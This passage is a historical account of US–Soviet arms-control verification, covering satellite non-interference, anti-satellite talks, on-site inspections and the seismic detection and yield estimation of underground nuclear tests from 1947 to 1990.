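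Moscow suspended construction that autumn and agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar. On 23 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar had been an open violation of the ABM Treaty. Later Russian accounts suggest that planners chose the site largely to save money, because following the rule would have meant building much farther north, on permafrost. If so, the visitors were right that the radar was not the start of a nationwide defence, even though it broke the treaty, as the American government had said.

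### Anti-satellite weapons

The Soviet Union had tested a satellite that could approach another and explode beside it, and it resumed these tests in 1976. Critics in the United States argued that the tests broke the promise not to interfere with NTM. The State Department replied in 1979 that the agreements did not prohibit developing such weapons. It said that using one against an American satellite engaged in verification would be a violation, but that this had not happened.

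The ABM Treaty's text suggests that a country may test an anti-satellite weapon against its own target. The treaty explicitly bans developing and testing certain weapons, such as mobile ABM systems, but its verification article bans interference, not weapons tests, and such a test does not interfere with another country's satellite. Still, a government that has an anti-satellite weapon ready can break its promise not to interfere within hours, and could do so just when the other side most needs its satellites.

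Harris, in *Breakout*, a top-secret RAND draft of about 1976, pointed out that the promise not to interfere also protected sensors only while they checked compliance with the agreements. Harris saw virtually no legal duty to leave the same satellites alone while they gathered other intelligence, such as following a war elsewhere. In practice, blinding a camera for one purpose and not for another would be difficult, but a Soviet lawyer could at least have argued during a regional war that the promise did not cover satellites watching it.

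Perry worried more about interference that nobody could prove. An open attack on American satellites would show that arms control had failed, but covert interference could look like a natural fault, and the United States had few satellites in reserve. Evidence of interference can be uncertain, as it was in 1975, when bright infrared light from Soviet territory affected American satellites and press reports accused Moscow of blinding them with lasers. Government analysts traced the light to large fires along broken natural-gas pipelines and found that American monitoring had not suffered.

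The two governments tried to negotiate a separate agreement on anti-satellite weapons, meeting in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979 and in Vienna that spring. Carter hoped for a ban, but the Pentagon wanted to keep developing an American weapon. The Soviet delegation wanted restrictions on the American space shuttle, which would be able to approach and retrieve satellites. The delegation also resisted protecting other countries' satellites and wanted to remain free to act against satellites it considered hostile.

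A ban on possession would have been very hard to verify because the Soviet interceptor was small and the type of rocket that launched it also launched other satellites. The United States kept only a few reconnaissance satellites in orbit at a time, so even a handful of hidden interceptors could have mattered. A ban on testing would have been easier to check, and might have been worth having because few commanders would rely on an untested weapon. The talks had produced no agreement when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the talks did not resume. In September 1985 an American fighter launched a missile that destroyed an old American research satellite. This test was also lawful under the State Department's 1979 interpretation.

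### Why inspectors and telemetry tapes were added

Perry had warned in 1977 that NTM might no longer be enough, and that negotiators would then have to bring on-site inspection back into the talks. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 provided for such inspections. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Earlier agreements had mostly counted launchers, but this one also required the destruction of the missiles themselves, including those in storage. Many of the missiles were mobile, and satellites could not show how many were in a warehouse.

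The SS-20 caused a problem because the treaty banned it but not the SS-25, which had a similar first stage and was made in the same factory at Votkinsk. American inspectors therefore lived outside the factory and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Other inspectors visited missile bases and watched the missiles being destroyed.

The change came partly because Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, was willing to accept inspectors where his predecessors had refused. The limits of sensors do not fully explain it, since satellites could not see into warehouses in 1972 either. Once Gorbachev accepted inspectors, the United States dropped its demand to inspect almost any suspicious site, partly because American agencies and weapons companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their own buildings.

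START I, signed in July 1991, limited the warheads on long-range missiles and set up about a dozen kinds of inspection. Inspectors could look under a missile's nose cone to confirm that it carried no more warheads than its owner had declared. The treaty also replaced SALT II's rule on telemetry. With narrow exceptions, each side had to broadcast all telemetry from its missile tests unencrypted, then give the other side tapes of it and the information needed to interpret them. The United States no longer had to reveal which measurements it needed, because it was entitled to all of them. It also depended less on where its listening posts were.

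Both treaties kept NTM and the promise not to interfere with them. Satellites could watch the whole country between visits and detect activity at undeclared sites.

### What protects the satellites now

In 2010, while the Senate was considering New START, Krepon, an arms-control specialist at the Stimson Center in Washington, listed the treaties that contained the promise. He warned that if senators rejected New START, the legal protection would depend on a 1974 nuclear-testing treaty and two treaties that Moscow might leave. The Senate approved New START, but the protection has since shrunk further than he feared.

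| Treaty containing the promise | Position after February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Ended in 2002 after US withdrawal |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Appears to remain in force |
| SALT II, 1979 | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ended in 2019 after US withdrawal |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, 1990 | Russia left in 2023, and the United States suspended participation |
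| START I, 1991 | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Not in force |
| New START, 2010 | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

New START was failing before it expired. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, and it expired without a successor in force.

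The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests, renews itself every five years unless one side gives notice. Its promise not to interfere with NTM covers those used to check that limit. Harris argued that a similar promise in the related 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions also gave some protection to missile monitoring, because the same satellites did both jobs. That argument applies to the 1974 treaty too, and may still hold for a satellite that photographs a Russian test site, but it is a weak basis for protecting a whole reconnaissance fleet. The 1974 treaty also does not ban concealment, so Russia and the United States can now hide their missiles from each other's satellites without breaking any arms-control treaty between them. China has never belonged to a treaty in force that contains the promise.

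The general rules of the United Nations Charter and the Outer Space Treaty still apply, including the treaty's duty to consult before activities that might cause harmful interference. Under a US–Soviet agreement of 1971, each side must tell the other at once about signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if this could create a risk of nuclear war. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, and the UN General Assembly called on other countries to do the same. Neither step was binding, and neither covered jamming or lasers. The United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed their own satellites in tests, but no country is known to have destroyed another's.

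## Detecting and measuring underground tests from abroad, 1947 to 1990

In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the US Army's chief of staff, gave the air force the job of detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. An air force office with the uninformative name AFOAT-1 began running the detection network in August 1948, according to Burr's *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System*. Only people with a high clearance and a need to know had any idea what the office did.

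A nuclear explosion in the open air throws up radioactive particles that the wind can carry across an ocean, and an aircraft can collect them on filter paper. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter that gave 85 counts a minute, 35 above the alert threshold. It was the network's 112th alert, according to Northrup and Rock, and the first caused by a Soviet test. Six days later the head of the CIA told President Harry Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, in a memorandum that Foreign Policy later publicized. The mix of plutonium and uranium in the debris suggested that the bomb was a near copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

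Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. The announcement shocked the Soviets, who had not known that the United States could detect a test, according to the History News Network. The United States kept its detection method secret for years, though the National Security Archive reports that Soviet intelligence soon learned it from spies at the British Embassy.

### Rainier and the Conference of Experts

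On 19 September 1957, the United States set off the first nuclear explosion that stayed entirely underground, a test in Nevada called Rainier. It released 1.7 kilotons, the energy of about 1,700 tons of TNT, compared with about 13 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb. Air sampling works only if debris reaches the air, so if a test like this left none there, a foreign government would have to rely on the tremor.

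The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismographs had picked up the Rainier underground test no more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. Seismologists protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the Alaskan record contained many other wiggles of the same size that day. Only someone who already knew when Rainier went off could have found its signal there.

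Rainier was still the only such test when scientists from East and West met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 for the Conference of Experts, which was to work out how to detect violations of a test ban. Eisenhower, by then president, had called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans wanted to find out whether one was feasible.

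The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. They even agreed on a plan to sample air over each other's countries, three years after Moscow had refused Open Skies. The country being overflown would supply the aircraft, foreign representatives would be on board, and everyone would know the route beforehand.

Underground tests were harder to detect than atmospheric ones. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the atmosphere, and thought existing seismic stations would detect those underground. Western delegates did not want to depend on stations run by the country under suspicion, because a technician could disguise an explosion by switching a few wires. Two young American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton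 or more, a number the Soviet delegation would not consider.

Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, found the compromise. His system would have 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected it to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as large as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The conference recommended the system on 21 August but did not settle who would send the inspectors. The West wanted every unexplained event inspected, while Moscow wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

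### From a tremor to an identified explosion

An underground explosion squeezes the rock around it and sends out pulses of compression, much like sound in air. Seismologists call these P waves. They travel faster than any other seismic wave and pass through the earth's deep interior. They are strong out to about 1,000 kilometres, then fade because a layer in the upper mantle spreads them out. Beyond about 2,000 kilometres they are strong again, which lets seismologists monitor a large country from outside its borders. In July 1985 instruments in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet test in Kazakhstan, 3,800 kilometres away, at about 30 times the background noise.

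Wind, ocean waves and traffic constantly shake the ground. To pick out a weak signal from this noise, seismologists place several seismometers a short distance apart in an array, shift their records slightly in time to line up the signal, and add them together. This strengthens the signal, while the noise partly cancels. The order in which the wave reaches the instruments also shows which direction it came from.

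Analysts must next decide which signals at different stations come from the same event. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's, so a network records many overlapping signals. Analysts look for a place, depth and time of origin that would explain all the arrival times in a group. They usually need at least three stations to do this with any confidence.

Analysts can rule out most seismic events by location and depth alone. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, estimated that more than 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep or in too unlikely a place to be nuclear tests. For the others, the experts of 1958 had relied on the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every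 distant station, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. In practice, the P wave, which arrives first, often rises so gradually out of the noise that analysts cannot tell which way the ground first moved.

Seismologists found a much better test in the 1960s by comparing two kinds of wave. P waves are body waves, which travel through the earth's interior. Surface waves spread along the outside, like ripples on a pond, and are much slower to rise and fall. An earthquake shears rock along a fault and generates strong surface waves. An explosion is a small, concentrated source and generates weak ones. Each kind of wave has its own magnitude scale. The body-wave magnitude is

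*m* = log (*A*/*T*) + *B*

where *A* is the size of the ground movement in nanometres, *T* is the time in seconds that one cycle of the wave takes, and *B* corrects for distance. The surface-wave formula has the same form. The scales are logarithmic, so one unit of magnitude means ten times the movement.

If an earthquake and an explosion have the same body-wave magnitude, the earthquake's surface waves are on average about six times as large, a difference of 0.8 in surface-wave magnitude. On a graph of one magnitude against the other, earthquakes and explosions fall into separate bands. By 1971 American researchers had shown that this pattern held for events in Nevada below magnitude 4, though the results were not published for several years.

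The method does not always work, because surface waves from small explosions are often too weak to measure at a great distance. It also made a 1989 mine collapse in Germany look like an explosion. The old method helped identify mine collapses. Scientific American's *Advances in Monitoring Nuclear Weapon Testing* explains that the first waves from these collapses showed the ground moving inward, which no explosion would cause.

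### New data and the big hole

The agreement of 1958 lasted about four months. In October the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada, two of which, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave useful seismic records. American scientists concluded that Rainier had been a weaker seismic event than they had thought, which meant that more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of a given size. In January 1959 James Wadsworth told Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, that Penney's system would work down to about 20 kilotons, not 5. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

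Soviet scientists at first refused to discuss the data because the Americans had not used the seismographs specified at Geneva. They later raised two better objections. Fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two tests were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, and the Americans had included stations in the zone where P waves fade, which lowered the average. Romney's estimate was in fact badly wrong. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists understood by the early 1970s that the true number of such earthquakes was about zero.

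Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised a more lasting problem in early 1959. A bomb packed tightly in rock melts and crushes its surroundings, producing a strong tremor. In a large enough cavity, the gas pressure spreads over walls that flex and spring back, so much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, who helped present the theory at Geneva, recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned" by an idea that implied Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money finding ways around it, but they accepted the theory after several meetings.

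It took years to find out how well decoupling works. In 1966 the United States fired 0.38 kilotons in a cavity that an earlier nuclear test had left in a salt dome, and the signal fell by a factor of about 70. Ten years later the Soviet Union fired 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity with an average radius of 37 metres. The cavity was too small for that yield. The signal fell by a factor of only about 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

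The cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield. The National Academy of Sciences' *CTBT Monitoring Capability* (2002) gives a radius of about 25 metres for one kiloton in salt a kilometre down. Ten kilotons would need a radius of about 54 metres, making the cavity wider than a football pitch is long. A cheating state would have to dig it in secret, hide the spoil or brine from satellites, and keep radioactive gas from leaking through the walls.

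Decoupling also does little to hide large explosions. Reducing the seismic signal by a factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by about 1.85. A one-kiloton test at the main Soviet site would normally have registered about 4.45, so full decoupling would bring it down to 2.6, where small earthquakes and mining blasts are common. A fully decoupled 150-kiloton test would still register about 4.2, which networks of the 1980s could easily detect. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1988 that nobody could plausibly hide a test above 10 kilotons this way. By 2002 the National Academy of Sciences had lowered the figure to 1 or 2 kilotons. Latter was right about the physics, and his warning mattered for a complete test ban, but it hardly mattered for a limit on large tests.

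### Vela Uniform and the worldwide network

The White House responded to the bad news of early 1959 by appointing a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner. The panel thought that decoupling would probably weaken signals about tenfold, but that the larger problem was how little anyone knew about seismology. American academic seismology had been receiving about $700,000 a year. The panel recommended spending some $18 million a year on better instruments and research, and the government did so. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA) ran the programme as Project Vela Uniform. According to *Vela*, the agency's short history, other parts of Vela developed sensors to detect explosions in space, in the upper atmosphere and under water.

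Vela Uniform paid for the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey supplied about 125 stations, most of them abroad, with identical instruments that recorded continuously on photographic paper. Before this, seismologists comparing records from two countries had to allow for differences between the instruments, and the institutions that owned the records rarely shared them. The network's records were open to researchers and helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. They also let people outside government make their own estimates of Soviet tests, which became important in the 1980s.

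Six of the network's stations recorded the first Soviet underground explosion, on 11 October 1961, although most lists omitted it until the 1980s. When the Soviet Union tested underground again on 2 February 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission announced it the same day.

An American test in December 1961 had been less reassuring. The United States exploded 3 kilotons in a bed of salt in New Mexico, and stations in Japan and Sweden recorded a stronger signal than that of a 5-kiloton test in Nevada. But seismic waves crossed that part of the country at unexpected speeds, so analysts miscalculated the location. Under the Soviet inspection proposals, the true site would have fallen outside the area open to inspectors. Analysts also calculated a depth of about 130 kilometres, when the bomb had been 350 metres down, so they would have classed the event as an earthquake. Corrections for local geology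 can remove such errors, but they require measurements that few Western seismologists could make inside the Soviet Union in 1961.

### Three inspections or seven

Meanwhile, diplomats were negotiating how many inspections the uncertainty called for. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below magnitude 4.75. It also asked to inspect about 30 per cent of the unexplained events above that threshold, which it estimated would mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Moscow accepted the threshold on condition that smaller tests stopped too, but rejected the quota. By 1961 it was offering three inspections a year.

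In the spring of 1962 Soviet negotiators withdrew even that and argued that each country's own instruments were enough to police a complete test ban. That June, other Soviet diplomats asked the United Nations to forbid intelligence-gathering by satellite. The two positions were more consistent than they look, because satellite photographs could help a bomber find an airfield, while a seismograph in Norway could at most reveal a Soviet test.

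Vela's results were reducing the number of events that needed explaining. Older records had suggested that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, and better data lowered the estimate to about 40. By August 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 a year to remain unidentified, and they said they would accept fewer than 12 inspections. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, Moscow offered to accept sealed recording stations on its territory. President Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections, and Khrushchev offered two or three. Early in 1963 the Americans came down to seven, but the Soviet Union stayed at three.

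Compromise was harder than the small gap between the two positions makes it look. The American rule of 1960, applied to 10 to 15 unexplained events, would have allowed visits to 30 per cent of them, or between three and five, close to what Moscow was offering. But Washington had since dropped the 4.75 threshold, so its new proposal covered smaller events, which were more numerous and harder to identify. The Americans also wanted enough visits to deter cheating, while Soviet leaders regarded any visit as a political concession that exposed the country to spying.

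A compromise on five inspections might not have saved the treaty. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that decoupling could weaken a test's seismic signal by a factor of 200, and Republican opponents were already attacking the administration for being too eager for a treaty. Richards and Zavales think a complete ban would have lacked the votes in the Senate even if Khrushchev had agreed to an acceptable number. Kennedy wanted more than the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs.

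On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not also ask for a pause in underground testing. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans tried once more for a complete ban and had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but the Soviet hosts said all their own seismologists were out of town or otherwise unavailable. The negotiators finished the text on 25 July, and ministers signed it on 5 August.

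The Limited Test Ban Treaty allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country, and it has no provisions for verification. Each government assumed it could check on the other with its own aircraft, satellites and seismographs, and neither asked the other to promise not to interfere with them. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, after the Joint Chiefs of Staff made a vigorous underground testing programme a condition of their support. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

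By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built Penney's network. The technical case against a complete ban had therefore rested on estimates that were much too pessimistic. Kennedy's advisers could not have known this, since the method of comparing body and surface waves was only just emerging. But the consequences were hard to undo, because weapons programmes on both sides came to depend on underground testing.

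### From magnitude to kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Monitoring had little to do with the choice of limit. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had suggested 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, according to *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). Then the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Any station in the world could detect and identify an explosion that size, but it was difficult to tell 150 kilotons from 200.

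Seismologists convert magnitude into yield with a formula of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

where *m* is the body-wave magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants that they work out from explosions of known size. To find the yield, they turn the formula round:

*Y* = 10^((*m* − *a*)/*b*)

The US government kept its constants secret, but other sets are public. The seismologist John Murphy published one for Nevada in 1981, and Frode Ringdal and two colleagues published one for the main Soviet test area in Kazakhstan in 1992. For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1, the Nevada constants give (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81, or 2.69, and 10 to that power is about 490 kilotons. The Kazakhstan constants give (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75, or 2.2, and 10 to that power is about 160 kilotons.

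| Test site | *a* | *b* | Yield at magnitude 6.1 | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | about 490 kilotons | 5.68 |
| Kazakhstan | 4.45 | 0.75 | about 160 kilotons | 6.08 |

The same recording can therefore fit a test at about the legal limit or one more than three times the limit. This is because the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock under Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, and absorbs less. Seismologists call the resulting difference in magnitude between the two sites the bias, and at 150 kilotons it is about 0.4 of a magnitude unit.

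There had been early signs of this. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported that it had shaken the ground as much as a five-kiloton explosion in Nevada would. Latter did not accept the report because it came without details, but by later formulas it was about right. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton nuclear explosion on the Alaskan island of Amchitka, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. American officials then had an example from their own territory of how far off the formula could be.

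The treaty required each side, after ratification, to tell the other the yields of two tests at each geologically distinct site, so that seismologists could work out the right constants. But the United States did not ratify it until 1990. Both governments said they would respect the limit from 1976, and for twelve years the Americans judged Soviet compliance without those yields, which would have made the task much easier.

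### The charges of cheating

In 1976 the Air Force Technical Applications Center, as AFOAT-1 was by then called, began to report Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a correction for bias, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet explosions. With the constants in the table, half the correction would make a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan look like one of about 260 kilotons. Such caution makes sense for an agency that warns of an enemy's strength, but it is much harder to defend when the same estimates are used to support an accusation.

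The Reagan administration made that accusation repeatedly, telling Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Supporters had two main arguments. In March 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any figure for the bias "at best an educated guess" and pointed to Shagan River, the part of the Kazakhstan site where most of the suspiciously large tests took place. It noted that the bias was the same for every test there, so analysts could compare them accurately. This is true, but such a comparison only ranks the tests and cannot show whether the largest was 150 kilotons or 250.

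The other argument was that the biggest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the limit took effect. If the Soviet Union had tested right up to 150 kilotons from the start, its later tests must have exceeded the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment answered that nobody knew whether the early tests had been that large. The pattern in the two years before the limit had been similar, and the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

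Most seismologists came to think the full correction was right because several kinds of evidence supported it. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity showed that the mantle under the western United States was hot. Surface waves largely avoid the hot zone, and they gave lower yields for the Soviet tests than P waves did under the Nevada formula. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues used public data to recalculate the yields of the six largest Kazakhstan explosions between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, P waves gave yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Adding surface waves where available brought the average to 150. They had chosen the correction to make the two kinds of wave agree, so the result was not independent proof, but it was consistent with the Soviet Union testing up to the limit and not beyond it.

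Several estimates were still above 150 kilotons, and officials emphasized this. American seismic estimates had an uncertainty of a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the American side in the testing talks, told senators in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. That could happen, but van der Vink and Paine put the chance that a 300-kiloton test would read 150 or less at under one in 40, and it was just as likely to read more than 600. A government could not count on such low readings through a whole series of tests, because if it regularly tested at 200 kilotons, the readings would cluster around 200.

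About half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons should produce estimates slightly above that limit. Depending on the method, some 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above it. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, they got estimates above the limit for about as many.

Officials also overstated the uncertainty. Yield estimates from P waves, surface waves and a third type of wave that travels through the earth's crust have largely independent random errors, so combining them gives a better estimate. If each method alone is accurate to within a factor of two, two together are accurate to within a factor of 1.6, and three to within 1.5. Most of the remaining error comes from the bias, which calibration can remove but averaging cannot.

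A fairly small group made this case. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study, Sykes and Richards had advised it, and Paine worked for an environmental organisation that campaigned for a complete test ban. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory had the opposite interest, since it designed nuclear weapons and wanted to keep testing them, but its statisticians had also concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. Milo Nordyke, who led the laboratory's verification programme, told a Senate committee about this finding in February 1987. That August, *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) traced the claims of cheating to a failure to allow properly for geology.

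Better data then supported them. In 1988 the two governments measured a Soviet test together. Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* gives a seismic estimate of 113 kilotons for the test, very close to the measurements at the site. A year later Soviet scientists published the yields of many past explosions. A Norwegian array had recorded four of these explosions. The signals were weak at that distance, but the array's measurements fitted the published yields to within about 30 per cent.

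The US government never formally withdrew the charge. In February 1990, President George Bush's first report on Soviet compliance stopped calling violations "likely" and instead stated that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty that September, after the two sides added new verification rules.

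## Seismic instruments on the rival's own soil, 1962 to 1990

An instrument inside the Soviet Union could have recorded small nuclear tests much more clearly than seismographs in Norway or Alaska. But the Soviet government, whose tests it was meant to detect, would have had access to it for years. Negotiators had been discussing staffed control posts on Soviet soil since the late 1950s. In 1962 American and Soviet leaders turned to sealed, unstaffed instruments, but no treaty providing for either kind of station came into force until 1990.

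### Black boxes, 1962 and 1963

In September 1962, scientists at a Pugwash conference in London, one of a series of East–West meetings on arms control, suggested sealed, unstaffed seismic stations, which soon became known as "black boxes". Later that month, before the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev (1962) took up the idea privately in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, calling it "a sort of mechanical control without men". He still thought each country's own instruments were adequate, but he would accept stations near the borders of the nuclear powers and two or three on each power's territory, in the areas with the most earthquakes.

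Khrushchev credited the idea to two British scientists, while Kennedy had heard that it was Soviet. Richards and Zavales trace it to three American and three Soviet scientists at the conference. Kennedy pointed out that none of the Americans was a seismologist or spoke for the government.

The seismic boxes suited Moscow because, unlike inspectors, they could not move around, question people or see inside buildings. In November Soviet delegates proposed that the boxes replace both internationally supervised stations and on-site inspections. They later agreed that international staff could help install the boxes.

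Kennedy replied in October, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that his scientists wanted many more than two or three stations. He added that a modest number of inspections would also be necessary, because some records would still leave the cause of a tremor in doubt.

In December Khrushchev named three sites. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, objected that all three lay outside the areas of highest seismicity. Stations there would help detect weak events, but he doubted they would do much to show which were earthquakes. He therefore wanted several stations around Kamchatka and several around Tashkent, though stations in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number needed on Soviet soil. He also wanted American or international observers to visit the boxes periodically and set up portable seismometers inside, presumably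 to check that the sealed instruments were reading correctly. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the three sites.

William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then met the Soviet diplomats Nikolai Fedorenko and Semyon Tsarapkin. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* includes an American outline of a station. It would have one set of instruments for rapid vibrations and another for slow ones, each measuring movement in three directions. It would store two or three months of data for couriers to collect.

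Foster's outline assumed ten stations in the United States, most of them beside existing observatories. Those stations would mainly check the observatories' own data, since a doctored record would not match the one from a sealed instrument nearby. Fedorenko had just handed over a list of 73 Soviet seismic stations and offered to send data from some or all of them to an international centre. A few well-placed sealed instruments might therefore have made data from a much larger Soviet network believable.

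Fewer boxes also meant that inspectors would have to search a larger area, because seismologists locate an event less precisely with fewer stations nearby. In 1961 the United States had proposed areas of 200 or 500 square kilometres, assuming that 19 internationally staffed stations would operate in the Soviet Union. With only a few boxes, it expected to need 700 to 800 square kilometres. A government that feared spies thus had a reason to accept more instruments, but Tsarapkin insisted that three in each country would be completely sufficient.

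Foster answered that three automatic stations were too few, though he thought this gap was perhaps smaller than the one over inspections. Richards and Zavales report that Washington might have settled for seven. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the two sides met ten times and exchanged lists of sites and measurements of background noise before Fedorenko ended the meetings on 31 January. In a later message to Khrushchev, the American and British leaders still called the difference over automatic stations "fairly narrow" (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*). The main obstacle was the number of human inspectors. Even if the two sides had agreed on that, they would still have had to decide who would build the stations, which became a serious dispute in the 1970s.

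### National seismic stations, 1977 to 1980

In 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began new talks on a complete test ban. By late 1978 they had agreed in principle to supplement the treaty with a separate verification agreement. The Americans and British wanted this agreement to include seismic stations on the territory of all three countries.

A British Foreign Office note, *Comprehensive Test Ban (CTB) Negotiations* (1978), describes the planned seismic stations. Engineers would bury a package of seismometers in a deep hole, with tamper-proof equipment at or just below the surface. A small shed would house the power supply, and a dish would ideally send the data to a satellite, so nobody would have to wait months for a courier. The stations would need no permanent staff, and the teams that installed and maintained them would include Russians.

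In June 1978 the United States proposed 15 of these stations at named locations in the Soviet Union, according to *CTB Negotiations*, a paper by British officials. Five of the locations already had seismic equipment. At least two stations were to grow later into arrays of about 25 instruments. Moscow suggested starting with existing stations and equipment, and adding equipment for continuous, authenticated data in a second stage. That autumn the Americans reduced their request to ten stations, because the planned treaty would now last three years instead of five.

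In November the Soviet side replied that it saw no need for any stations, but would accept ten if the United States and Britain each accepted ten too. Its list for Britain had one site in Scotland and nine in places such as Pitcairn, Belize and Hong Kong. British officials thought nobody could seriously expect them to test a bomb in any of these places. They could probably have found nine harmless alternatives, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office file *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty national seismic stations* (1979). Some would have been so noisy that they added nothing to Soviet monitoring unless a test took place within a few tens of kilometres. The Russians had indicated that they cared less about technical justification than about "equal obligations".

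Soviet negotiators then refused to discuss most other questions about the stations until Britain gave a number. The American negotiator, Herbert York, suspected they might use a low British figure to demand fewer stations in the Soviet Union. Margaret Thatcher's new government offered one station, which Moscow called totally unacceptable. British officials had privately thought six stations in the Soviet Union would be technically acceptable for a three-year treaty, which left some room to compromise.

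The two sides also disagreed about whose equipment would go into the Soviet holes. In July 1979 York told the Soviet delegation that it must be American-made. The Soviets treated this as an unpleasant surprise, and York conceded in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* that earlier American statements had never emphasized the point much. The Soviets wanted to buy American components and two complete stations.

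By the spring of 1980, officials in Washington were worried about the technology they would be giving away. They considered replacing the most advanced parts and withdrawing an offer to lend Moscow a prototype, according to another U.S. Department of State *Editorial Note*. Unless Soviet engineers could take a station apart, they would have to accept a foreign device on trust, but taking it apart would teach them how to build one.

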